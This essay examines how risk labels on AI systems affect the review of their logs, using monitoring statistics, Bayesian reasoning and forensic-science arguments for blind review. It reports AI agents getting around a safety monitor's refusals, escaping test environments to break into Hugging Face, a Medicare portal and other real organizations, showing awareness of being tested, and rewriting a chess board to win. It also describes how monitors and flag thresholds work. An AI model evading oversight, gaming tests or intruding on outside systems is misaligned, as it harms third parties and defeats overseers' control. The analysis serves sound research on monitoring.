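# How Risk Labels on an AI System Change the Review of Its Outputs

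## Risk labels and the review of AI logs

A risk label is a prior statement that an AI system is dangerous or untrustworthy. Developers, regulators and investigators attach these labels to systems. People and monitoring programs then review the systems' logs, which record the requests each system received, the text it wrote and the actions it took. Reviewers often know the label before they open the log. Knowing it may help them notice faint signs of danger, but it may also make ordinary entries look suspicious.

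Coding agents are AI systems that run commands on a computer to finish a programming task. An agent's log might show that it tried to download a software package, the network blocked the request, and the agent then got the same package from a different server. A reviewer who thinks of the system as a programming assistant sees what most engineers do when a download fails, while a reviewer who has just read that the system can break into well-protected networks may see the same log entry as an agent getting round a security control.

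A reviewer can resolve some of the ambiguity by reading further up the log. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after a second model has refused an agent's command as unsafe and told it not to try anything similar. Retrying a similar command counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, nearly always by retrying, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a companion test with obstacles in the working environment, such as access-denied errors, Sol looked for another route in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. By this scoring, the second download is a violation if the agent had met a restriction and worked around it, and the log will usually show whether it had. The rates also suggest that log entries showing workarounds are common, at least where testers have put an obstacle in the way.

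### What a label claims

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, which covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model can reach a level called High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was the first model to receive this designation.

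The evidence came partly from long trials on real software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours, but that build lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit. It also broke the protections of an operating-system kernel within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its tests therefore support the designation less firmly than OpenAI's own trials do.

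A capability label describes what a system can do, not what it tends to do. Astra is more capable than Sol and has a higher cyber designation, but it drew fewer than half as many serious flags in a test by OpenAI. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write the next turn, and ran the same monitor over both sets. The monitor marked 34 of Astra's turns at severity 3 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, against 73 of Sol's.

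That comparison has two weaknesses. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol, and this awareness could have improved its behavior, though the difference in conduct between the models remained when OpenAI excluded those runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found worse behavior in simulated hacking exercises, whose results OpenAI published in the same card. Astra attacked open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. To judge how Astra is likely to behave, a reviewer needs to know which of these settings a log resembles, and the "Critical" label does not provide that information.

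A "Critical" label on an ordinary user's log also refers to abilities that the safeguards mostly withhold from that user. Astra's strongest cyber abilities are available only through special access tiers, and ordinary users get the restricted configuration. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit with Daybreak Blue, a tier for vetted defenders, and 2.4% without it.

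Some capability labels are precautions. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but it applied the label because it could not rule the capability out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on September 1 it announced that it believed Astra had reached that level. Astra's High label in biology is still a precaution. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four evaluations, two of which OpenAI suspects have become too easy to be informative, and the company says laboratory studies may still change the conclusion. A reviewer cannot tell from the labels alone that OpenAI believes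 Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity but assigned High in biology as a precaution.

According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026 and rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's determination that both of those models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating in AI self-improvement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own capability label, CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons.

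Other risk labels are legal categories, such as the European Union AI Act's class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A reviewer can learn something from this label about the computing power used to train the model and the developer's duties, but very little about the log under review.

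Conduct labels are based on what a system has already done, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A record of incidents is closer to a claim about tendencies than a capability level or a legal category is. But reviewers can apply that record to the wrong system. Astra took no part in the break-in, as OpenAI pointed out, yet a reviewer who treats "OpenAI's agents" as a single system could easily hold it against Astra.

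### From log to verdict

A log goes through several steps, most of them automated, before anyone reaches a verdict on whether an output is a sign of danger. OpenAI has published more about this process than about most of its safeguards, and its account shows where a risk label can enter the process.

The developer first chooses which logs to examine. It might sample one conversation in a hundred, or read everything from a system that worries it. OpenAI chose near-complete coverage for Astra. It monitors all tool-using work by Astra models inside the company, and at launch it extended similar monitoring to tool-using work by outside customers. The monitoring does not cover the Chat Completions programming interface, because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Certain requests through another interface carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can process only single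 exchanges, not whole conversations.

Reading more of a system's logs can by itself add incidents to its record. Suppose two systems behave identically and handle the same amount of work, but a developer reads every log from the labelled one and a tenth of the logs from the unlabelled one. The labelled system's record will show about ten times as many incidents, and someone may then cite those incidents as a conduct label.

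Next comes an automated reviewer, a classifier or language model that reads logs and scores or flags them. OpenAI runs two such systems on Astra:

- The misuse monitor deals with harmful help to users. A fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which sorts the response into a list of threat types and blocks it if the risk is high.
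- The misalignment monitor deals with things the agent does without authorization, such as moving sensitive data or making destructive changes that the user did not request. It works from the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), its actions and the conversation.

OpenAI has since described a longer chain for its internal traffic. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the layers run from probes on the model's internal activity, through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, to a human response.

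A language model that scores logs works from written instructions, which can include a risk label as background. OpenAI's card describes a check of whether Astra behaved well because it had guessed how testers were watching it. OpenAI had another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read Astra's reasoning. In the instructions, OpenAI described the decoy planted in the test environment and warned the scoring model against reading too much into a general awareness of being tested. This background was about the test, but a developer could as easily add a statement about the model, such as "this model has Critical cyber capability." OpenAI's description of what its misalignment monitor reads does not mention a risk designation. The comparison of Astra with Sol does not show what effect adding one would have, because OpenAI compared two models and did not present the same log under two labels.

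A flag marks an output for closer review. The flagging threshold is the level of suspicion needed to flag an output, and a developer can lower it for a system it considers dangerous. OpenAI describes its thresholds for Astra's external misalignment monitor as "conservative". In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI linked its extra care to the model's cyber capabilities and warned customers that the system may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In this case, the label affects the review openly, as a matter of policy.

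User accounts can also have risk labels. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it makes the model refuse more requests and gives the monitors more context. A risk label on an account is separate from one on a system, but a reviewer may see both in the same file.

When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in certain products, the user may be the first person to judge it. The user can read an explanation alongside the agent's actions and decide whether it is safe to continue. Inside OpenAI, the monitor pages staff who can stop the work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier version of the internal monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which went to the company's safety and security teams. Staff who were deliberately testing the system triggered many of those alerts.

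Whoever gives the verdict works from a case file, which might include the flagged passage, the automated score, a written explanation and the model's name. Any of these can contain a risk label. The name alone may convey the label, since a safety reviewer at OpenAI who reads "Astra" presumably knows its designation.

Escalation usually follows the verdict, but in automated systems it sometimes comes first. The misalignment monitor can pause or end a conversation without waiting for a person. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds go to deeper automated review and in some cases to manual review, after which OpenAI may add monitoring, restrict the account's access or ban it. Added monitoring creates more chances for flags. The consequence was milder with GPT-5.3-Codex, where classifiers sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*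 page for developers. That label was a precaution, but it still changed which model answered some customers. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that it also tracks flags during training and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a run.

### Four rates

Four numbers describe how well the review of logs works. The counts below come from an invented example in which a monitor reads 100,000 logs, each containing one output that is either dangerous or harmless.

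| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are dangerous, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of dangerous outputs that the monitor flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags, 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are dangerous, 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

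The last figure surprises many people because a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate is accurate. But harmless logs outnumber dangerous ones by about a thousand to one, so even a 1% false positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the base rate were 1% and the monitor performed the same, it would flag 900 dangerous outputs and 990 harmless ones, and precision would rise to just under half. A reviewer therefore needs some idea of the base rate to judge how likely a flagged output is to be dangerous, and a capability level does not provide it.

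OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 tasks as serious. That 0.063% is the share of all outputs flagged as serious, not one of these four rates. To calculate precision, people would have to check the 34 flags and count the true cases. To calculate recall, they would also have to search the other 54,184 tasks for cases the monitor missed. OpenAI gives more information about severity 4, the level for conduct that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Up to the release of Astra, that level had appeared only as a false positive or in synthetic tests, so its precision on real traffic was zero. Precision near zero is expected when an event is that rare or has never happened.

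The published evidence on recall is harder to use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI stated that its internal monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. Employees report what they notice, so this measures recall only on conspicuous cases. To test its misuse monitor, OpenAI built a set of examples from borderline real conversations, cases from its investigations team and synthetic data. This set can be used to estimate recall and the false positive rate on hard cases, but not precision in everyday use, because OpenAI chose the proportion of dangerous examples. Finding cases that both the monitor and employees missed requires auditing ordinary traffic, and OpenAI now lists audits of its current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitors.

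## The case for letting reviewers use the label

In the invented example above, precision rose from about 8% to just under half when dangerous outputs became ten times as common, although the monitor worked just as well as before. The case for using a risk label starts from this effect. If one system produces dangerous outputs more often than another, a flag on its logs is more likely to be correct. A reviewer who ignores which system wrote a log will trust the first system too much, suspect the second too much, or both.

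### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 100 is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule then needs only one multiplication:

odds of danger after reading the log = odds of danger before reading it × likelihood ratio

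The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the output is dangerous than if it is harmless. When its download was blocked, the agent fetched the package from a different server. Suppose, for illustration, that this pattern appears in 40% of dangerous logs and 2% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 40 divided by 2, or 20.

Suppose two systems produce identical logs, with a pattern that is 20 times as likely when an output is dangerous as when it is safe. Dangerous outputs make up 1 in 10,000 of the first system's work, so the pattern raises the odds of danger from 1:9,999 to 20:9,999, a probability of about 0.2%. The second system has a risk label, and dangerous outputs make up 1 in 100 of its work. The same pattern raises its odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%.

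Counting logs gives the same answer. In a million logs from the first system, the pattern appears in 40 of the 100 dangerous logs and 19,998 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about 0.2% of the logs that show it are dangerous. In a million from the second, it appears in 4,000 dangerous logs and 19,800 harmless ones, so about 17% of the logs that show it are dangerous. A reviewer who investigates any log with more than a 5% chance of danger should pass a log with the pattern from the first system and investigate an identical log from the second.

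This calculation assumes that the reviewer gets the likelihood ratio from the log alone and that the ratio is the same for both systems. If the label has already influenced how the reviewer reads the log, it will be counted twice. The ratio may also differ between the systems, because customers may give a system with strong hacking skills more security work, in which harmless logs often contain odd network requests. If 10% of the second system's harmless logs showed the pattern, the likelihood ratio would fall to 4 and the chance of danger to about 4%, below the reviewer's bar.

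The label also matters less as the evidence in the log gets stronger. With a likelihood ratio of a million, the chance of danger would be about 99% or higher for both systems, so a reviewer could ignore the label with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Unequal costs

A second argument concerns what happens when the reviewer is wrong. A false alarm may cost an hour of somebody's time, while a miss may leave an intrusion running for weeks. A flag is worth raising when the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of raising it. If p is the chance that the output is dangerous, that means:

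p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The reviewer should flag a log when the odds of danger are higher than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the threshold is odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. The log from the labelled system, at 17%, is well above that threshold, while the one from the unlabelled system, at 0.2%, is below it.

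The label might not affect the decision if misses were weighed differently against false alarms. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 0.1% and the reviewer should flag both logs. If a miss were only three times as bad, the threshold would be 25% and the reviewer should flag neither. In this example, the label changes the decision only when a miss is between about 5 and 500 times as bad as a false alarm. So people who stress how catastrophic a miss could be are sometimes unknowingly arguing for flagging the pattern on every system.

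OpenAI applies a low threshold for warning organizations about what its agents have done. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* quotes the company as erring "on the side of notification" when an agent's activity exposes a possible security flaw, even if it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by then. Sending a warning takes OpenAI little effort, but the recipient has to investigate it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance program, needed its security analysts and penetration testers to confirm the flaw OpenAI had reported. A mistaken warning could take up the same kind of staff time, and a sender that considers only its own effort will set the threshold too low.

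When missing a dangerous output would be much worse than raising a false alarm, that difference justifies a flag, but it does not make the output any more likely to be dangerous. A reviewer who flags a log with a 0.2% chance of being dangerous should still expect to find nothing wrong 499 times in 500, and should not record a verdict of danger just because a miss would be terrible.

### Who ties scrutiny to a label

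Developers and regulators already act on a version of this view. OpenAI designates Astra as Critical, monitors it almost completely, and uses "conservative" flagging thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. Supervisors in older fields such as banking and tax practise risk-based supervision, examining the institutions they consider riskiest more often and more closely.

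A model's record of conduct can have the same effect as a designation. OpenAI describes pausing access to one of its models after problems appeared in a limited deployment. The company built new evaluations based on those problems, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access "under continued monitoring".

Most of these practices are about how much to read, and OpenAI's thresholds are also about when to flag. Bayes' rule supports the stronger claim that the label should also affect what a reviewer concludes from a particular log. Someone can accept closer monitoring of Astra and still want the reviewer to judge the log without knowing that Astra wrote it.

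### Anthropic's search of its test logs

The best evidence for using the label would be a case where reviewers passed a set of logs, became suspicious of the system after an incident, then reread the logs and found real danger they had missed. Two discoveries in the summer of 2026 look at first like such cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained access. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

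In all three incidents, Anthropic had given Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. The two that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the break-ins.

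Anthropic's review was prompted by an incident at a rival company, not by a new label on Claude or a discovery about its past conduct. Anthropic reasoned that if one company's models could get out of a test environment, another's might too. This was still a use of prior information, and it worked, but the information was about a type of failure that several companies might share. Anthropic also knew from the incident what to look for. "Did the model reach the internet?" is a narrower question than "Is this model dangerous?", so general suspicion is less likely to sway the answer.

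Anthropic also does not report that anyone had read these logs and judged them harmless. It acknowledges that it and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved, could have reviewed the transcripts or network records more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped. This suggests that they read too little, but it does not show whether a first reviewer made a wrong judgement.

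Some of the warning signs were also obvious. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and each time it eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 prepared to publish a malicious software package and reasoned early on that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and the package ran on 15 real systems. An attentive reader of these passages would hardly have needed a risk label to look further.

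A reader of the logs needed the right information about the test. Breaking into a company's systems is expected in a capture-the-flag exercise, so anyone who believed the environment was sealed had reason to see most of each log as ordinary. Anthropic observes that a test range containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk. It also ran the models without the misuse classifiers and monitoring that it applies to released models, to measure their full abilities. Reviewers who give more attention to whatever is labelled dangerous will give less to whatever seems safe, and here the intrusions happened in a setting that seemed safe.

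Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic's later, wider search identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. The three incidents disclosed in July involved three different Claude models but a single partner. Knowing who built a test would therefore have been more useful for finding these incidents than knowing which Claude model took it, unless that partner had built nearly all the tests.

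### OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal

The second discovery concerns an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents released in the Australian parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. On June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records.

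OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on September 10. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and said the Australian investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

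OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack three weeks before August 12, which suggests that the attack prompted the review. But Information Age's entry for that date doesn't give a reason for the review or indicate that anyone had checked the agent's run in June. The case shows that a search of old logs can find a serious intrusion the victim missed, but not that suspicion corrected an earlier verdict.

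Past incidents are more clearly linked to the search OpenAI has carried out since, which The News International presents as a response to the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions. OpenAI is working backwards month by month through 50 petabytes of records, using AI for much of the sifting, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The search has already found a June intrusion into a New South Wales government website. At that price, even a company willing to read everything has to decide what to read first, and it is sensible to base that decision on a record of incidents. But to show that its suspicion was justified, and that it didn't find more incidents simply because it read more, OpenAI would have to search a comparable set of logs from systems with clean records and find fewer.

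Old logs are useful only if the developer has kept them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not kept about 10% of the logs of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face case. A risk label could justify keeping a complete record from the start, without requiring anyone to read any entry with more suspicion.

The Hugging Face case comes closer to an example of a first review passing over a sign of danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27, about two weeks before the attack. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that,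 with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

By Bayes' rule, the earlier sightings should have raised the odds that the June alert was serious. This is a good argument for showing a system's incident record to whoever handles the next alert. It is weaker as evidence that suspicion improves verdicts in general, because people remember the alert only because of the attack. To judge the on-call decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts turned out not to be serious.

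### The missing number

The main objection to using the label is that reviewers seldom know how much it should raise the base rate, and the calculation needs that number. The result in the worked example depends on an invented figure, a hundredfold increase. The table keeps the likelihood ratio at 20 and the unlabelled base rate at 1 in 10,000, and varies only the effect of the label.

| Effect of the label on the base rate | Resulting base rate | Chance that the log is dangerous | How many times costlier a miss must be to justify a flag |
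|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 500 |
| Doubles it | 1 in 5,000 | 0.4% | 250 |
| Raises it tenfold | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 50 |
| Raises it a hundredfold | 1 in 100 | 17% | 5 |

A reviewer cannot tell from the label "Critical in cybersecurity" which row of the table applies. Even the direction is uncertain, since Astra drew fewer serious flags than Sol despite its higher designation. Those flags are not confirmed cases of danger, but they don't support assuming that Astra belongs near the bottom of the table.

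Defenders of the label can reply that ignoring it also means assuming a number. A reviewer who treats labelled and unlabelled systems alike has chosen the second row, with no more evidence for it than for the others. This reply is strongest for conduct labels. If a system has broken into outside networks and its developer has not changed it since, a reviewer has good reason to think it is more likely to do so again than a similar system with a clean record, even without knowing how much more likely.

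Searches of old logs could gradually supply the figures. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The true rate could be higher, because this one counts only detected intrusions. It also comes from exercises that instructed the model to attack something, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic gives one total for all its models, so a reviewer cannot tell from it whether Mythos 5 is riskier than Opus 4.7. Measuring the effect of a label would require separate counts for labelled and unlabelled systems doing similar work, with equally thorough searches of both.

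For capability labels, a better reply is based on how much harm misbehavior could do. A system that can break into well-protected networks can do more damage when it misbehaves, even if it misbehaves no more often than a weaker one. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to flag its ambiguous logs more readily, without assuming anything about the base rate. How much more readily depends on how much worse a missed problem is than a false alarm, which somebody still has to estimate. The system's capability also gives the person who then reads the flagged log no reason to think it is more likely to be dangerous.

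## The case for keeping the label out of the verdict

Advocates of blind review, in which the reviewer does not know the label, can accept that a system's record can be accurate evidence about the chance of danger and still object to the reviewer using it. Their case is best developed in forensic science. A fingerprint examiner who learns that the suspect has confessed has good reason to believe that the prints match, but that reason does not come from examining the prints.

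### What a finding should report

In 2015 the US National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the Justice Department, urged examiners to rely only on "task-relevant" information. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, explains that information is task-relevant to a fingerprint examiner if it changes either the probability of seeing this evidence if the prints came from the same finger or the probability of seeing it if they came from different fingers. A curved surface can distort a print, so the examiner should know about it. A confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, but it doesn't affect how similar two prints from one finger tend to look.

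For a log, a risk label is task-irrelevant if both of these equations hold, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(log | dangerous, label) = P(log | dangerous)

P(log | harmless, label) = P(log | harmless)

In the invented example of the blocked download, the label changed how many dangerous logs there were but not how often the pattern appeared in dangerous or harmless ones, so it was task-irrelevant. If extra security work makes the pattern more common in the labelled system's harmless logs, the second equation fails and the label becomes task-relevant. An advocate of blind review can respond by telling the reviewer that this customer tests networks for a living. That fact explains the odd requests better than "Critical in cybersecurity" does, and it makes the log look less dangerous, which a reviewer would be unlikely to infer from an alarming label.

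The psychologist William Thompson had earlier defended blind review in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (2011). He imagines an examiner who cannot decide whether a smudged print matches, hears that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and reports a match. Confessions are usually true, so the examiner is now more likely to be right. But the court already has the confession and needs to know what the print adds to it. If the confession raises the examiner's false positive rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a reported match loses 90% of its value as evidence, other things being equal. Examiners can therefore make their own conclusions more accurate while making the court's verdict less accurate, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox.

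Some crime laboratories withhold task-irrelevant information, but some forensic scientists think the gain in accuracy from having it is worthwhile. *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, an overview of the field, calls this "a persistent counterargument" to withholding it. *More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a post on a forensic science and law blog, compares the argument to statisticians' frequent preference for a biased method of estimation because its answers tend to be closer to the truth.

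The forensic argument applies best to reviewers who report to somebody else, and less well to a responder working alone. Thompson expects a physician making a diagnosis, or a medical examiner ruling on a cause of death, to consider everything, because nobody else will combine the evidence. A fingerprint examiner, by contrast, supplies one piece of evidence to a judge or jury. Log review often lacks this division of labor. The on-call staff who handled OpenAI's alert in June, before the Hugging Face attack, had to decide whether to stop an evaluation as well as describe what the agents had done.

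Telling reviewers about the label and asking them to ignore it is unlikely to be enough. Thompson describes a consumer study in which people compared four pairs of socks and tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right. They denied that position had affected them and praised the socks instead. If log reviewers are equally poor at noticing what influences them, their sincere assurances that the label made no difference are weak evidence.

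### Counting the label twice

In the invented example, the label raised the odds of danger about 101-fold before anyone opened the log. The final odds of 20:99, a probability of about 17%, already include that increase.

Suppose the reviewer also reads the pattern as more sinister because of the label. If the label receives its full weight a second time, the calculation becomes:

20:99 × 101 = 2,020:99

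That is a probability of about 95% for the same log. Of a million logs from the labelled system, 23,800 show the pattern. A reviewer who believed the 95% figure would expect about 22,700 of those to be dangerous, but only 4,000 are.

Double counting can make a log look suspicious when it contains no evidence either way. If dangerous and harmless work are equally likely to produce a log, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of danger should stay at 1%. Counting the label again raises that chance to 51%.

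Few reviewers would repeat the whole adjustment, but repeating part of it still inflates the estimate. If the label makes the pattern seem ten times as incriminating as it is, the reviewer arrives at about 67% instead of 17%. How much this matters depends on the decision. A reviewer who investigates every log above 5% will investigate this one whether the estimate is 17%, 67% or 95%, but one who withdraws a system when the chance of danger passes 50% will withdraw this one only because of the double counting.

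A reviewer and a manager can also count the label twice between them. If the reviewer uses it to settle a close call and reports "dangerous", a manager who knows the label may treat the report as independent evidence and add the label to it. Thompson expects jurors to do the same when a confession has influenced a fingerprint match, since they believe they are hearing two separate pieces of evidence.

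Reassuring information can cause the same error. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, imagine a fingerprint examiner whose own analysis narrowly favors a match. The examiner learns that a colleague's DNA test was negative and, because DNA tests are generally more reliable, reports "no match". The court sees two results in the suspect's favor and acquits. If it had known that the results conflicted, it might have asked for more tests. A log reviewer who has heard that a system is well behaved could likewise fail to report a warning sign.

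Blind review keeps the label's benefit if someone adds the label afterwards. A reviewer can report that the log gives a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 for danger, and a manager can then multiply the labelled system's odds of 1:99 by that ratio. The probability of danger is still 17%, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The Bayesian argument therefore supports using the label once at some point in the process, but the person reading the log doesn't need to know it.

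This works in the example because the reviewer can put a number on the evidence. Forensic examiners in some jurisdictions, particularly in Europe, report a likelihood ratio, but critics object that nobody has adequately validated the numbers. Thompson replies that a plain "match" depends on the same unvalidated judgement and hides the uncertainty. A log reviewer would have the same problem, since nobody has counted how often ordinary agents respond to a blocked download by trying another server.

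### When two reviewers agree

Organizations often ask for a second opinion before acting on a serious flag. Suppose each of two reviewers is 20 times as likely to call a log dangerous when it is dangerous as when it is harmless. If they make their mistakes independently, two verdicts of danger multiply the odds by 400, which raises the chance of danger for the labelled system from 1% to about 80%. If the second reviewer just copies the first, the second verdict adds no evidence, and the chance stays at 17%, where the first verdict left it.

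Two reviewers who both know the label are only partly independent, because it may lead each of them to resolve the same ambiguity in the same direction, even if they never speak to each other. Blinding them removes only the shared error that comes from the label. They still read the same log, and one misleading passage could fool them both.

Josiah Sutton's wrongful rape conviction in Texas shows how such agreement can mislead. The victim identified Sutton, and a DNA analyst reported that he could not be excluded as a source of the sample. Thompson found that the analyst knew about the identification before running the test, and that the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. Later DNA testing excluded Sutton. Thompson inferred from the record that this knowledge influenced each witness, but the court plainly had less independent support than it seemed to have.

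A risk label can bias log review at more than one step. An automated reviewer might flag a log partly because the reviewer's instructions describe the system as dangerous. A person who has seen both the score and the label then confirms the flag, and the confirmed incident goes into the system's record, where it becomes a reason to suspect the next log. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and his colleagues argued in 2017 that biases at different stages of forensic work can build on one another in this way. Gebharter and Sikorski cite a later simulation that produced such effects, though a simulation cannot show how often they occur in real laboratories.

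### Expecting AI systems to scheme

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute make a similar argument about their own field. They compare research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers who badly wanted the animals to talk recorded impressive combinations of signs, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, and neglected to count the unimpressive ones. The psychologist Herbert Terrace eventually reviewed recordings of every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

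Summerfield and colleagues think that many AI safety researchers are open to the same error, because they belong to a close community that already worries about dangerous AI. In one study they cite, language models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, which they accept as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it could also have been playing badly. A reader who expects cheating can interpret a bad move as cheating, much as a reviewer who expects an intrusion can interpret a second download as part of one.

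Summerfield and colleagues also ask whether the behavior itself is alarming or only the scenario around it. A model told to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down may waver between the two instructions, and researchers may describe this as resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers there too, researchers need a less dramatic explanation for the shutdown result.

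*Lessons from a Chimp* offers the closest parallel to log review in the literature on blinding, because the researchers it critiques were interpreting what AI systems wrote and did. But it is a critique, not an experiment. Its examples show that some interpretations went beyond the evidence, but not whether expectation was the cause. Testing that would require giving the same transcripts to readers with different expectations.

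Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that researchers should accept weak evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They answer that the seriousness of an outcome should not affect judgments about whether it is happening. The same distinction applies to logs, where the possible harm from missing a danger can justify a flag but not a verdict of danger.

No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, respond to several of the criticisms. They agree that many experiments are artificial and that showing what a model can do is different from showing what it tends to do, so they look at real use. From more than 183,420 transcripts shared on X, they identified 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only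 1.7-fold, so more discussion does not easily explain the whole increase.

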